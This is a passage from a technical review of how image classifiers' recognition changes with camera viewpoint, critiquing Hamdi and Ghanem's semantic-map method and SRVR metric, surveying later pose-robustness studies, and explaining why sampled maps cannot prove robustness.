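Anyone who implements the method from the paper will run into several errors. The derivations for one and two parameters mostly have the right signs, and working through them gives these corrections, where r = b − a is the vector of widths:

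| Expression | As printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Area term of the naive loss, main text | +∫f | −∫f |
| Naive penalty in n dimensions, lower bounds | +λr | −λr |
| Naive penalty in n dimensions, upper bounds | −λr | +λr |
| White-box limit for a, term in f(b) | +(β/2) f(b) | −(β/2) f(b) |
| Widths in both algorithms | r = a − b | r = b − a |
| Initial upper bound in both algorithms | u₀ − ε | u₀ + ε |

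The penalty error would affect the naive method most, because a penalty with the wrong sign favors wider boxes and the box would grow without limit. The reversed widths matter most when there are two parameters, as in the experiments. The product of two negative widths is positive, so dividing it by a negative width reverses the direction in which the scores move the sides. The white-box error has little effect because β is so small.

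The experiments probably didn't contain the penalty error. The error would have made the naive boxes the largest of the three, but Hamdi and Ghanem report that they were usually the smallest.

### The Semantic Robustness Volume Ratio

To turn boxes into a score, Hamdi and Ghanem define the Semantic Robustness Volume Ratio, or SRVR, of a network for a class z as

SRVR_z = (average volume of the robust region around u₀) / (volume of Ω)

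The average is over starting points u₀ in Ω and shapes in the class. A network that recognised every shape from every view would score 100%. In practice, the researchers used the same four starting points throughout, with azimuth and elevation as the parameters. They averaged the sizes from the naive, black-box and white-box methods, then averaged over the ten classes and 100 shapes. Four of the shapes were difficult to render, so the researchers replaced them with others from the same classes.

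The table lists their results with the top-1 error, the percentage of ImageNet test photographs for which the network's first answer is wrong. The last column converts each SRVR into the side length of a square covering that share of Ω, which measures 360° by 100°.

| Network | SRVR | Top-1 error | Equivalent square |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 43.45% | 57° |
| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 30.98% | 59° |
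| ResNet50 | 16.79% | 23.85% | 78° |
| InceptionV3 | 7.92% | 22.55% | 53° |

The SRVR depends on how the recognised area is divided as well as on its total size, so ResNet50's 16.79% is not the share of views from which it recognises objects. Suppose that the boxes fill each plateau exactly and the starts are spread evenly over the map. If a network has one plateau covering 40% of the map, 40% of the starts land on it and each produces a box covering 40% of the map, so the SRVR is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If the same area is split into four separate plateaus of 10% each, the SRVR is 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 4%. This drop is reasonable for a measure meant to expose scattered failures.

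### Accuracy and semantic robustness

Hamdi and Ghanem's main finding is that accuracy doesn't determine semantic robustness. InceptionV3 makes slightly fewer errors than ResNet50 on photographs, yet its average robust region is less than half the size of ResNet50's. The traps in InceptionV3's maps are further evidence. AlexNet also matches the SRVR of a network with about half its error rate.

Still, the finding depends entirely on InceptionV3. The other three networks rank in the same order by accuracy and by SRVR, with ResNet50 first, then VGG-11, then AlexNet. If the measurement is right, one exception among four networks shows that the two measures can disagree, but it is too little evidence to tell how often they do. It is also weak support for Hamdi and Ghanem's suggestion that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness explains the differences, since the two rise together in the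 other three networks.

The abstract of the version Hamdi and Ghanem published in 2020 refers to networks with "comparable accuracy". This is true of ResNet50 and InceptionV3, whose accuracies differ by 1.3 percentage points, but not of AlexNet.

The paper gives no error bars, so it is hard to tell which gaps between networks are real. If the standard deviation of box sizes across shapes is about equal to their mean, which is a guess, averaging over 100 shapes would leave a standard error of about a tenth of each score, or 1.7 points for ResNet50 and 0.8 for InceptionV3. ResNet50's lead of at least seven points would be much larger than this error. The other three networks are within 1.8 points of each other, and their order could well change with another 100 shapes, so the table doesn't establish that InceptionV3 is less robust than AlexNet.

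Testing more shapes would not remove the uncertainty caused by the choice of starting points. The definition averages over all of Ω, but each of the four fixed points accounts for a quarter of the result. If one of them lies in a trap that InceptionV3 has for many chairs and ResNet50 doesn't, the gap between the networks will look larger than it is. Drawing new starting points at random for each shape would avoid this and also give an estimate of the error.

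Averaging the three methods' results is harder to defend. Hamdi and Ghanem do it because the methods predict different regions, and they call the average a "middle estimate". But under the printed rules, a square box stops growing at a score of about 0.1 with the naive method, about 0.03 with the black-box method and close to zero with the white-box method. The methods therefore measure different quantities, and their average doesn't correspond to any particular definition of a robust region. Reporting each method's results separately would at least show whether ResNet50 ranks first under all three.

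A network's confidence also affects its SRVR. In the earlier two-label example, tripling the raw outputs lowered the score at a failure from 0.27 to 0.05 without changing any answer. A square naive box stops growing when the average score at its corners falls to 0.1, so it stops at the sharper network's failures but keeps growing through the original network's. The sharper network therefore gets smaller regions and a lower SRVR. Hamdi and Ghanem describe InceptionV3 as very confident, so some of its deficit may come from sharper scores rather than more mistakes.

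This effect and choosing the shapes by ResNet50's scores both bias the results toward the paper's conclusion. ResNet50 still seems likely to be more robust to viewpoint than InceptionV3 on these renders, but the factor of two between them is probably too large.

Some of these doubts would be easy to settle. Complete maps already exist for two parameters, so one could compute the share of grid points where the margin m(u) is positive and measure the connected areas directly, without choosing starting points, step sizes or penalties. Testing more networks would also help. PyTorch, the software library that supplied the four networks, lists a top-1 error of 22.63% for ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet50, and 22.55% for InceptionV3. If ResNet-101 also had much larger regions than InceptionV3, the small difference in accuracy could not be the reason.

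## Checking a map against photographs and newer classifiers

A semantic map made from renders is useful only if the classifier also fails on photographs of the views marked red and succeeds on photographs of those marked blue. Researchers can check this by photographing a real object from the views that failed, drawing the same views with a second renderer, or comparing renders with photographs taken from known angles. Using a second renderer takes the least work, but it can share faults with the first that don't occur in photographs.

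Any such check needs a baseline. Suppose a classifier gets 3% of the renders and 3% of the photographs right, and the two results have nothing to do with each other. They will still agree on 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94%, of the views, simply because nearly everything fails. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) uses one to compare the errors of people and networks. It would work just as well for comparing a map with a set of photographs. The early render studies report raw percentages, which makes some of their results look stronger than they are.

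### Strange poses

The studies from 2018 to 2023 tested networks that newer models have since replaced. The studies' designs are still worth knowing because anyone checking a map today faces the same problems.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 three-dimensional models of vehicles and other traffic-related objects, and kept the 30 most realistic. Their main network was InceptionV3, which had the deepest traps in Hamdi and Ghanem's maps. Before looking for failures, they rendered each object from 36 ordinary views. InceptionV3 classified 83% of these renders correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs, so it had no general difficulty with renders.

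They then placed the objects in random poses, with any rotation about three axes and any position within the camera's view, near or far. For the median object, InceptionV3 was right in 3.09% of poses. These poses included buses on their roofs and buses far from the camera, and the correct answers were concentrated among the close ones, so the result doesn't mean that a car's camera would miss 97% of school buses.

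Their test of small changes is closer to what a semantic map measures. They started from poses that InceptionV3 recognised and changed one parameter at a time. The smallest change that caused a failure was typically about 10° of yaw (turning left or right), 8° of pitch or 9° of roll. Since they tried only 100 random values per parameter, smaller changes may also cause failures.

Alcorn and colleagues also collected poses that InceptionV3 misclassified with high confidence and tested other networks on them. AlexNet failed on 99.9% of them and ResNet50 on 99.4%. These rates are weak evidence that failures carry over between networks, because AlexNet failed on 99.67% of random poses in another of the paper's experiments. Better evidence is that 27.7% of ResNet50's wrong labels matched InceptionV3's, out of a thousand possible labels. The paper also tested YOLOv3, an object detector trained on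 a different photograph collection, on both kinds of pose. For 13 of the objects, it failed on 75.5% of the poses that InceptionV3 had misclassified, but on only 19% of those that InceptionV3 had recognised.

To compare renders with photographs, the researchers found pictures of 17 objects for which they had an exact 3D model, such as a particular car. They matched the pose and background by hand. InceptionV3's top prediction was the same for the photograph and the render in 71% of 56 pairs.

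They also collected 150 Internet photographs that InceptionV3 misclassified and reproduced the poses as renders. Where the photograph showed an unusual pose, 98.3% of the renders failed too. Where it looked like an ordinary ImageNet picture, InceptionV3 recognised about 45% of the renders. This experiment started with failed photographs, whereas a mapmaker starts with a failed render and wants to know whether the photograph will fail. The 98.3% is also hard to interpret, because renders in strange poses nearly always fail anyway. They then filmed four real objects, including an umbrella and a street sign, and found misclassified frames at odd angles. Such failures therefore occur with real cameras, but the films don't show how often the renders predict them.

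In the study's lighting test, the median object's accuracy varied by at most 2.3 percentage points between bright, medium and dark scenes. Alcorn and colleagues reasonably conclude that networks are vulnerable to strange poses in any light. But an accuracy of 3% has almost no room to fall, so lighting could still matter a great deal in the views that a network normally recognises.

### From one renderer to another

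Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues (2021), in *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments*, altered the surface textures of ten household objects until a classifier failed on renders from PyTorch3D, a fairly simple differentiable renderer. They then moved the altered objects to Unity3D, a game engine with much more realistic materials and light, and tested 60 views of each. On average, the attack removed 89% to 99% of InceptionV3's original accuracy in PyTorch3D, depending on how much the textures could change, but only 31% to 38% in Unity3D. The effect varied widely between objects. One became unrecognisable in both renderers, while another became slightly easier to recognise in Unity3D.

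Failures caused by the camera's position should carry over to a different renderer better than this. An attack on textures can exploit fine details that another renderer draws differently, but turning an object changes its outline in much the same way in any renderer. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) reports the numbers needed to check this prediction.

ViewFool is a method of searching for bad views. It uses a neural radiance field, or NeRF, which is a network fitted to pictures of one object from many sides so that it can draw the object from new angles. The search learns a probability distribution p over six camera parameters, three for rotation and three for position. It repeatedly draws cameras from p, classifies the resulting images and shifts p towards the cameras with the highest loss. The quantity it maximises is

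average classification loss over p + λ × entropy of p

The entropy measures how spread out p is. With λ = 0, the search against ResNet50 found narrow patches of failure, with a standard deviation of 4.6° in yaw. With λ = 0.01, the standard deviation rose to 21.6°. A wide patch is easier to hit with a hand-held camera and less likely to come from a flaw in the NeRF. But a search that favors wide patches can miss small ones.

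Dong and colleagues fitted a NeRF to each of 100 synthetic objects, found the worst view, and rendered the same view from the original 3D model. They call the renderings of the 3D models "real", but the objects are synthetic, so the experiment compares two renderers. The table gives ResNet50's error rates with λ = 0.01.

| What the camera may do | Random views, NeRF | Worst view found, NeRF | Same view, original model |
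|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 38% | 67% | 46% |
| Rotate | 52% | 96% | 92% |
| Both | 54% | 98% | 91% |

Failures from rotation carry over almost completely from the NeRF to the original model, but failures from shifting the camera mostly don't. In the NeRF, the shifted views found by the search fail 29 points more often than random views. In the original model, those same views fail only 8 points more often than that random rate. This supports maps of azimuth and elevation, but a map of camera distance or of the object's place in the frame needs more checking.

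Dong and colleagues also tested real objects. They took 100 phone pictures of each of eight objects, fitted the NeRFs, searched for the worst views against ResNet50, and then filmed the objects from roughly those positions. ResNet50 misclassified between 81% and 100% of the frames for seven objects, but always recognised the eighth, an orange. Alcorn and colleagues also found ball-like objects much easier. Going from a failed render to a camera is the right direction for a mapmaker. The test would be stronger with matching films from views that the search found to be safe, because the table shows that ResNet50 fails on about half of random views anyway.

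They then turned the search results into a benchmark, ImageNet-V, with 10,000 renders of the 100 synthetic objects from views chosen to fool ResNet50. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested scored between 70% and 80% on natural views, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. Because the ImageNet-V views were chosen to cause errors, these results don't show what share of a map is red.

### Training on the failing views

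Alcorn and colleagues tried to reduce AlexNet's errors by adding failing views to its training data. Its error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7% on the 30 training objects but was still 89.2% on seven new ones, so the network had mostly learned the particular objects.

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, did better with a method called VIAT. They used 1,000 objects from 100 classes and a search that learns several patches of bad views at once. During training they shared the bad views between objects of the same class, since one sofa tends to fail from the same directions as another. ResNet50's accuracy on adversarial renders rose from 9% to 60%, and that of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, rose from 29% to 83%. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs hardly changed. (Simply adding random views took ResNet50 to 34%.)

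The gain is much smaller on photographs from other collections. ResNet50 rose from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet, which shows household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places, and from 64.7% to 66.0% on CO3D, a set of videos filmed while moving around everyday objects. On five categories from another video collection, it gained between 0.5 and 5.5 points.

Part of the reason may be that photographs contain fewer extreme views, so there is less to gain. The network may also have learned to handle bad views only in images that look like the training renders. Splitting the photographs by viewpoint would separate these explanations. If the gain is large on the rare bad views and zero elsewhere, the training has worked. Without that split, a network's improvement on a rendered map is weak evidence that it will do better on photographs.

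Ruan and colleagues also built a larger benchmark, ImageNet-V+, from the same 1,000 objects. VIAT raises one classifier's accuracy on it from 24% to 79%, but nine tenths of those objects were available for training, so this figure overstates how well the method works on new objects.

### What scale has changed

Larger models and training data from the web have narrowed the viewpoint gap since 2019, and at least one model has nearly closed it on a simple test. But the gap remains in most of the models researchers have measured.

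On ImageNet-V+, the best of 40 classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 29%, while BLIP-2, a vision-language model with 1.2 billion parameters, scored 58%. But BLIP-2 scored 84% on ordinary renders of the same collection of objects, so bad views still lowered its score by 26 points. A version of CLIP with 150 million parameters scored 38% on ImageNet-V+ and 67% on the ordinary renders, a difference of 29 points. The larger model was much better overall, but bad views lowered its score by almost as much. *Omniview-Tuning* (2024) used extra training on many viewpoints to raise the average score of OpenCLIP models on viewpoint benchmarks by 9 to 10 points.

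Ollikka and colleagues compared networks with people on rendered objects from 51 ImageNet categories, shown upright and in unusual poses. The task was to choose the correct label from two. The wrong label was usually one that EfficientNet, a strong image classifier, had confused with the right one. Five other large image classifiers averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones, where guessing gives 50%. They also scored at least 91% when the objects were within 10° of upright, so the look of the renders was not the main cause of the errors. The best of the five scored 70.1% on rotated objects despite being trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, so a huge collection of photographs was not enough by itself. The table gives the results for rotated objects.

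| Viewer | Correct on rotated objects |
|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 79.7% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 69.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.8% |

The two Gemini models were about as good as people. Ollikka and colleagues can't say whether this is because the models process pictures differently or because they were trained on different data. The test's design partly explains the other scores, because nearly half of the rotated images were ones that EfficientNet had got wrong. But the five image classifiers averaged only 80% even on the poses that EfficientNet recognised.

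Choosing between two labels is also much easier than choosing among a thousand. The test checks the margin against only one other label, so a model could pass it and still have red patches on its semantic map. All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues, whose tests of CLIP on rendered household objects appeared earlier, also tested it on photographs. On video frames from CO3D, CLIP's first answer was right for 79% of the stable views, 68% of the unusual ones and 48% of the accidental ones. On their renders, it was right for 40%, 22% and 1%. The order is the same, which supports using renders to find weak views. However, accuracy on unusual views was almost half below that on stable views for renders, but only about an eighth below for photographs. Some of this difference comes from the datasets, as the photographs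 had fewer and more distinct categories, and some of their unstable frames were blurred or partly covered.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

A map made on a plain background can't reveal the problems that other backgrounds cause. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. The accuracy of a CLIP model fell by 24 points on average. It barely changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others.

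The same paper gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that CLIP recognises many objects by their surroundings. In an older benchmark of animals on familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds, CLIP misclassified 32% of the easy pictures and 47% of the hard ones. When Agarwal and colleagues examined which parts of each image had determined the answer, they attributed only 6% and 7% to the background. Most failures were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The edited pictures also have a weakness, because the editing model may change the object too. The paper's own benchmark also varies viewpoint and scale, but not lighting.

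Results for newer image models depend heavily on the object. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well a model's features identify the parts of an image from unfamiliar viewpoints. DINOv3, a recent model trained without labels, generally did best, but at extreme angles it was among the worst for coat racks and guitar stands. SigLIP2, the successor to the SigLIP model in the table, got substantially worse at extreme angles. An average over all classes would hide DINOv3's poor results on coat racks and guitar stands, which is a good reason to keep publishing maps for individual objects.

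Vision-language models also have trouble when a task involves more than one view. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), models judged from pictures how far a task had progressed, and most did substantially worse when the camera angle differed from the demonstration's. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) found that both open and proprietary models struggle to match objects across several views of a scene. Neither benchmark tests whether models can name a single object. A model could recognise a chair from every side and still fail to work out that two pictures show the same chair. These results therefore don't establish that the classification maps of current models have holes, but they make it unwise to assume that the holes have gone.

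### What to report beside a map

A map should come with the name of the renderer and the settings that affect the image, including lighting and mesh resolution. Alcorn and colleagues found that the differentiable renderer Hamdi and Ghanem later used produced visibly poorer images until the meshes were divided into about 15 times as many triangles. Rendering a sample of views again in a second renderer would show how much such details matter.

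The background can matter just as much. Meloni and colleagues placed each object on a black or white background, whichever gave the higher accuracy. That is a reasonable way to start from well-recognised objects, but it overstates the classifier's robustness. Recomputing the map with a few photographic backgrounds would be a better test.

Dong and colleagues avoided ShapeNet because its models lack realistic textures, but Hamdi and Ghanem took all their shapes from it. Their finding that InceptionV3 has the smallest robust regions may therefore depend partly on how well each network recognizes objects with plain surfaces. A simple check is to report accuracy on ordinary views of the renders alongside accuracy on photographs of the same classes, as Alcorn and colleagues did.

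The phone procedure from *ViewFool* is a good model for measuring agreement with photographs, because the map and the photographs show the same object. One could photograph 100 views where the classifier recognised the render and 100 where it failed. Suppose it recognises 85 photographs in the first group and 40 in the second. The raw agreement is (85 + 60) / 200 = 72.5%, chance agreement is 50%, and κ is 0.45. It also helps to report the failure rates, which are 60% for photographs of red views (where the render failed) and 15% for blue ones.

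An existing photograph collection is an easier substitute, but its viewpoints need checking first. *Every9D-22M* found that the views in ImageNet3D cluster around the object's horizontal plane, and that models trained to estimate orientation from a wider range of views did considerably worse on ImageNet3D. Agreement with such a collection would be weak evidence about the top and bottom of a map, where the object is seen from above or below.

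A map can exaggerate every network's failures and still rank the networks correctly, so the ranking needs a separate check. *Who Is Ego?* (2026), a study of identifying who is wearing a camera, shows how to report both. It tests the ranking by correlating the scores of 24 methods on simulated and real recordings, and it separately measures how much one model's scores differ between the two. Matching the simulated cases to the real ones reduced that difference from 10.0 points to 4.5 for human wearers, so more than half of the apparent flaw in the simulation came from comparing different mixtures of easy and hard cases.

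## Why a clean map is not a guarantee

A semantic map can look clean even though the classifier has a trap. The definition of a robust region allows traps, the growing algorithm may never test the classifier where a trap lies, and a small trap can fall between grid points.

### A robust region can contain a trap

Take a box that spans 90° of azimuth and 60° of elevation. The score for the correct label is 0.95 everywhere except in a trap of 10° by 10°, where it is 0.05 and a wrong label gets nearly all the rest. The trap covers 100 of the 5,400 square degrees, a share of p = 1/54, so

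average = 0.95 − 0.9 × p ≈ 0.933
variance = 0.9² × p × (1 − p) ≈ 0.015

With ε_m = 0.1 and ε_v = 0.05, the average must be at least 0.9 and the variance at most 0.05. The box meets both conditions, so it is a robust region in Hamdi and Ghanem's sense, even though the classifier is wrong throughout the trap. The trap covers under 2% of the area, but a camera that circles the object at the trap's height is in it for 10 of the 90 degrees it travels, or 11% of its path.

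The definition allows far more than this. The average score can fall short of 1 by at most ε_m, and each point that scores 0.5 or less falls short by at least 0.5, so such points can make up at most a fraction 2ε_m of the box, which is a fifth when ε_m = 0.1. A box that scores 1 on four fifths of its area and 0.5 on the rest still passes, with an average of 0.9 and a variance of 0.04.

A larger box can contain a larger trap and still pass. In a box of 30° by 20°, the same trap would lower the average to 0.80 and the box would fail. But the SRVR rewards large boxes, which have the most room for failures. Stricter thresholds reduce the size of the traps that can pass but do not rule them out. To exclude them, the definition would have to limit the lowest score in the box instead of the average, and no finite set of samples can establish the lowest score.

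### The corners may never reach the trap

Suppose the box now covers azimuths from 0° to 90° and elevations from 0° to 60°, with the trap at azimuths 65° to 75° and elevations 25° to 35°. The growing algorithm starts at the centre, (45°, 30°), and measures scores only at corners.

While the corner scores are equal, the growing box stays square, so its corners move along the two diagonals through the starting point. When the right-hand corners reach an azimuth of 65°, their elevations are 10° and 50°, which are 15° below the trap and 15° above it. Once the right side passes 75°, the box contains the whole trap, but the algorithm has not measured any scores inside the trap.

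Such misses are common. If the finished box is 60° square and a trap is placed at random inside it, the diagonals miss a 10° trap 36% of the time and a 5° trap 67% of the time. The corners also move in jumps. On a plateau with a score of 0.95, the black-box rule widens the box by about 17% per step, so by the time the box is 50° wide, each corner moves more than 4° per step in both parameters.

The box may keep growing even if a corner lands in the trap. Under the naive rule, the two ends of a side would then average 0.5, and a square box stops growing only when that average falls to 0.1.

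### Failures between the grid points

A full map would expose this trap, because a grid with a point every three degrees puts at least nine points inside it. Smaller traps can fall between the points. A randomly placed square trap w degrees wide, with w less than 3, has a (w/3)² chance of containing a grid point, which is 44% for a trap 2° wide and 11% for one 1° wide.

The map can miss a failure region that is narrow in only one direction. A strip just under 3° wide could run between two columns of points from the bottom of the map to the top. It would cover almost 300 square degrees, about three times the area of the trap above.

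The chance of hitting a trap gets much smaller with more parameters. On a grid of eight parameters with points 36° apart, like the earlier coarse grid, the chance of hitting a trap 10° wide in every parameter is (10/36)⁸, or about one in 28,000.

In their comparison of methods, Hamdi and Ghanem write that grid sampling "fully identifies" a network's semantic map. They define N as the number of samples needed to fully characterise a parameter, so the claim is true by definition if N is large enough. But we can't tell from the samples whether N is large enough, and Hamdi and Ghanem don't derive their grid spacings from how fast the scores change.

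Some sharp changes between grid points are likely. If an object is 200 pixels wide in the image, turning it by 0.6° moves the middle of its front surface by about one pixel. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) showed that shifting a picture by one pixel can make the score for the correct class drop sharply. For some networks, the output changed on up to 30% of images after a one-pixel shift.

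Newer models have the same weakness. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the representation of about 40% of test images in models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Their method reduces the rate at which such shifts fool these models to below 5%, with a 1% drop in accuracy. These results make it unsafe to assume that the score changes smoothly as an object turns three degrees, but they can't be used to estimate how many failures a map misses, because shifting a photograph is different from turning an object.

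### A limit on how fast the score can change

Samples can become a proof if we also know a number L such that, for every pair of parameter values u and v,

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L × |u − v|

This is the Lipschitz condition. With azimuth as the only parameter, L is the most the score can change per degree.

If the samples are h degrees apart, every azimuth is within h/2 of some sample u_i. Between samples, the score can therefore fall at most L × h/2 below the nearest measured value:

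f(u) ≥ f(u_i) − L h/2

The correct label is sure to win if its score stays above one half. The condition on the samples is therefore

f(u_i) ≥ 0.5 + L h/2 for every sample

(At exact equality the score could touch 0.5 and tie, so a strict proof needs slightly more.)

If the score can fall from 1 to 0 within two degrees, L is at least 0.5 per degree. With L = 0.5 and the teapot's spacing of h = 2, a proof would require every sample to score 1.0. A softmax score never quite reaches 1.0, so no map with that spacing could be a proof, however good it looked. With h = 0.2, each sample only needs to score 0.55. Covering the full circle then takes 1,800 images, which the computer we assumed earlier can process in under a fifth of a second.

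Using both neighbours of a gap gives a better bound. The score can fall at a rate of L from the left-hand sample and must climb back at no more than L to reach the right-hand one, so the lowest value it could take in between is

(f(u_i) + f(u_(i+1)))/2 − L h/2

With L = 0.5, two neighbours that both score 0.95 can be at most 1.8° apart, and two that both score 0.6 can be at most 0.4° apart, so more samples are needed where the score is low. Piyavskii and Shubert separately published an algorithm in 1972 that does this by always taking the next sample where the current bound is worst.

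The same argument applies to the margin m(u), with zero in place of 0.5. The margin can change up to twice as fast as a single score, because the true label's score may fall while another label's rises.

As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks built to have a known L, we can't infer anything about robustness from a large margin unless we know L. An ordinary network can have a larger margin than one of these networks and still lose it over a much shorter distance.

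### The count in more dimensions

On a grid with n parameters and spacing h, the point farthest from any sample is the centre of a grid square (or its equivalent in more dimensions), at a distance of h√n/2. The condition becomes

f(u_i) ≥ 0.5 + L h√n/2

For Hamdi and Ghanem's grid, with n = 2 and h = 3, L = 0.5 would require a score of 1.56. If the score is 0.95 at every sample, the spacing must be at most 1.27°, so covering their range takes about 22,000 images instead of 4,000, which is easy to do. The table shows the effect of adding parameters, assuming that each has a range of 360°, the score is 0.95 at every sample, L is 0.5 and the computer handles 10,000 images per second.

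| Parameters | Largest spacing | Images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80° | 200 | 0.02 seconds |
| 2 | 1.27° | 80,000 | 8 seconds |
| 3 | 1.04° | 42 million | 69 minutes |
| 4 | 0.90° | 26 billion | 30 days |
| 5 | 0.80° | 1.8 × 10^13 | 57 years |
| 8 | 0.64° | 1.0 × 10^22 | 33 billion years |

The spacing has to shrink as parameters are added, so these counts grow even faster than those of a grid with a fixed spacing.

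Choosing the points better can't remove this growth if the method uses only L and the measured scores. Suppose every sample scores 0.95 and some point c is more than 0.9° from all of them. A score function could equal 0.95 at every sample but fall by 0.5 per degree towards c, dropping below one half there. It would satisfy the same L, so the measurements can't rule it out. The samples must therefore leave no gap of that size anywhere, and the number of balls of a fixed radius needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (Benning, 2025) uses the same covering argument to count how many samples are enough.

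Flat functions are the hardest to certify, so certifying a plateau is difficult. In *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) study how many evaluations it takes to find a function's maximum and prove that the answer is within ε of it. For a constant function, one evaluation finds the maximum, but proving that no hidden bump rises more than ε above it takes about (L/ε)^d evaluations, where L is the Lipschitz constant and d the number of dimensions. The same holds for proving that a plateau has no hidden trap, since a trap is a bump turned upside down.

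### Samples give only a lower estimate of L

The steepest slope between samples on the map gives only a lower bound on L. The slope between two samples is |f(u_i) − f(u_j)| / |u_i − u_j|, and L can be much larger than any of these slopes. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so two points 3° apart can't have a slope above 0.33 per degree. If the score falls from 1 to 0 within half a degree, L is at least 2 per degree, and a 3° grid understates it by a factor of six or more.

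The estimate is also circular, because it comes from the same map it is used to certify. If we render a teapot from the front and the back and both images score 0.95, the measured slope is zero. Putting L = 0 into the condition would seem to prove, from two images, that the classifier recognises the teapot from every angle. The cleaner a map looks, the smaller the estimated L and the easier the condition is to meet.

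A safety factor doesn't solve this. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) multiplies the largest slope found so far by a number greater than 1, but the estimate is guaranteed to be large enough only in the limit of infinitely many samples. In the teapot example, the largest slope found is zero, so the estimate is zero for any factor.

GeoRobust, introduced by Wang, Xu and colleagues in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (2023), uses this approach to test classifiers on photographs that it rotates, shifts and rescales. It measures the margin at the centre of each box of parameters and keeps splitting the boxes that look most likely to contain the minimum. It then estimates a lower bound on the margin by subtracting the steepest observed slope times a measure of the best box's size, and counts a photograph as verified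 if this estimate is positive.

GeoRobust's search converges to the true minimum if the margin obeys the Lipschitz condition. But it needs on the order of (K/ε)^n rounds, and the constant K is unknown, so nobody can tell from the results when to stop. The tool also revises its estimated bound whenever it finds a steeper slope, whereas a proved bound would not need revising. In all five tests on two small image collections, GeoRobust's verified accuracy matched that of a dense grid search. Wang and colleagues treat the grid search as ground truth, but it also checks only a set of samples. The agreement is good evidence that the tool rarely misses what a grid would find, but it is no evidence about failures that both miss.

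### Computing L from the classifier

The other way is to calculate a bound on L from how the score is produced. The renderer turns parameters into pixels and the network turns pixels into a score, so L is at most the network's constant times the renderer's.

The simplest upper bound on the network's constant is the product of its layers' constants, which Brau and colleagues describe as far too pessimistic in most cases. If each of fifty layers could amplify a change by a factor of 1.5, the product would be more than 600 million, and the grid would need an extremely small spacing. The true constant is usually smaller because the worst cases of different layers rarely coincide, but proving how much smaller takes a lot of computation. Calculating it exactly is NP-hard, and *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that exact calculation remains a problem even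 for the constant in a small neighbourhood of one image.

Attention layers, which most newer image models use, have no finite constant over all possible inputs, so the simple multiplication doesn't work for these models. A finite constant could still exist for actual images, because pixel values are limited to a fixed range.

Better methods exist for small networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) calculates provable upper bounds that hold near a given input and uses them to certify a classifier of handwritten digits. Engineers can also build a network from layers whose constants are at most 1, so that the whole network's constant is at most 1. Neither option gives a useful L for the InceptionV3 that Hamdi and Ghanem mapped, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet.

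### Rasterised images jump

Even a good constant for the network would not be enough, because the renderer doesn't have one. Hamdi and Ghanem used the Neural Mesh Renderer from *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (Kato, Ushiku and Harada, 2017). Like most fast renderers, it uses rasterisation. It projects the object's small flat faces onto the image and gives each pixel the colour of the frontmost face that covers the pixel's centre.

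As the camera turns, the edge of a white chair may move towards the centre of a black pixel. The pixel stays black until the edge reaches its centre, then turns white at once. If its value changes from 0 to 1 over a millionth of a degree, the slope is a million per degree. The same change over a smaller turn gives a larger slope, so no finite L covers the jump.

Occlusion causes the same problem inside the object's outline. When a chair leg slides in front of the seat, pixels switch from the seat's colour to the leg's. *Plateau-reduced Differentiable Path Tracing* (2022) attributes such jumps both to projecting the faces onto the screen and to determining which face is in front.

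A single pixel usually has little effect on the score, so most jumps in f are probably small. But many pixels can switch at the same angle. For example, if the straight side of a piano is parallel to the columns of the image, a hundred pixels may change colour at once. A proof would have to bound how many pixels can switch between two samples and how much they can change the score, and the Lipschitz condition alone doesn't bound either.

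Smoothing the edges helps, because a pixel that mixes the colours on both sides of an edge changes gradually as the edge crosses it. But the usual shortcuts only approximate that mixture. The method in *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (2020) is exact only for horizontal or vertical edges that extend beyond the pixel, and it misses some of the object's outline where the triangles are too small to cover a pixel's centre.

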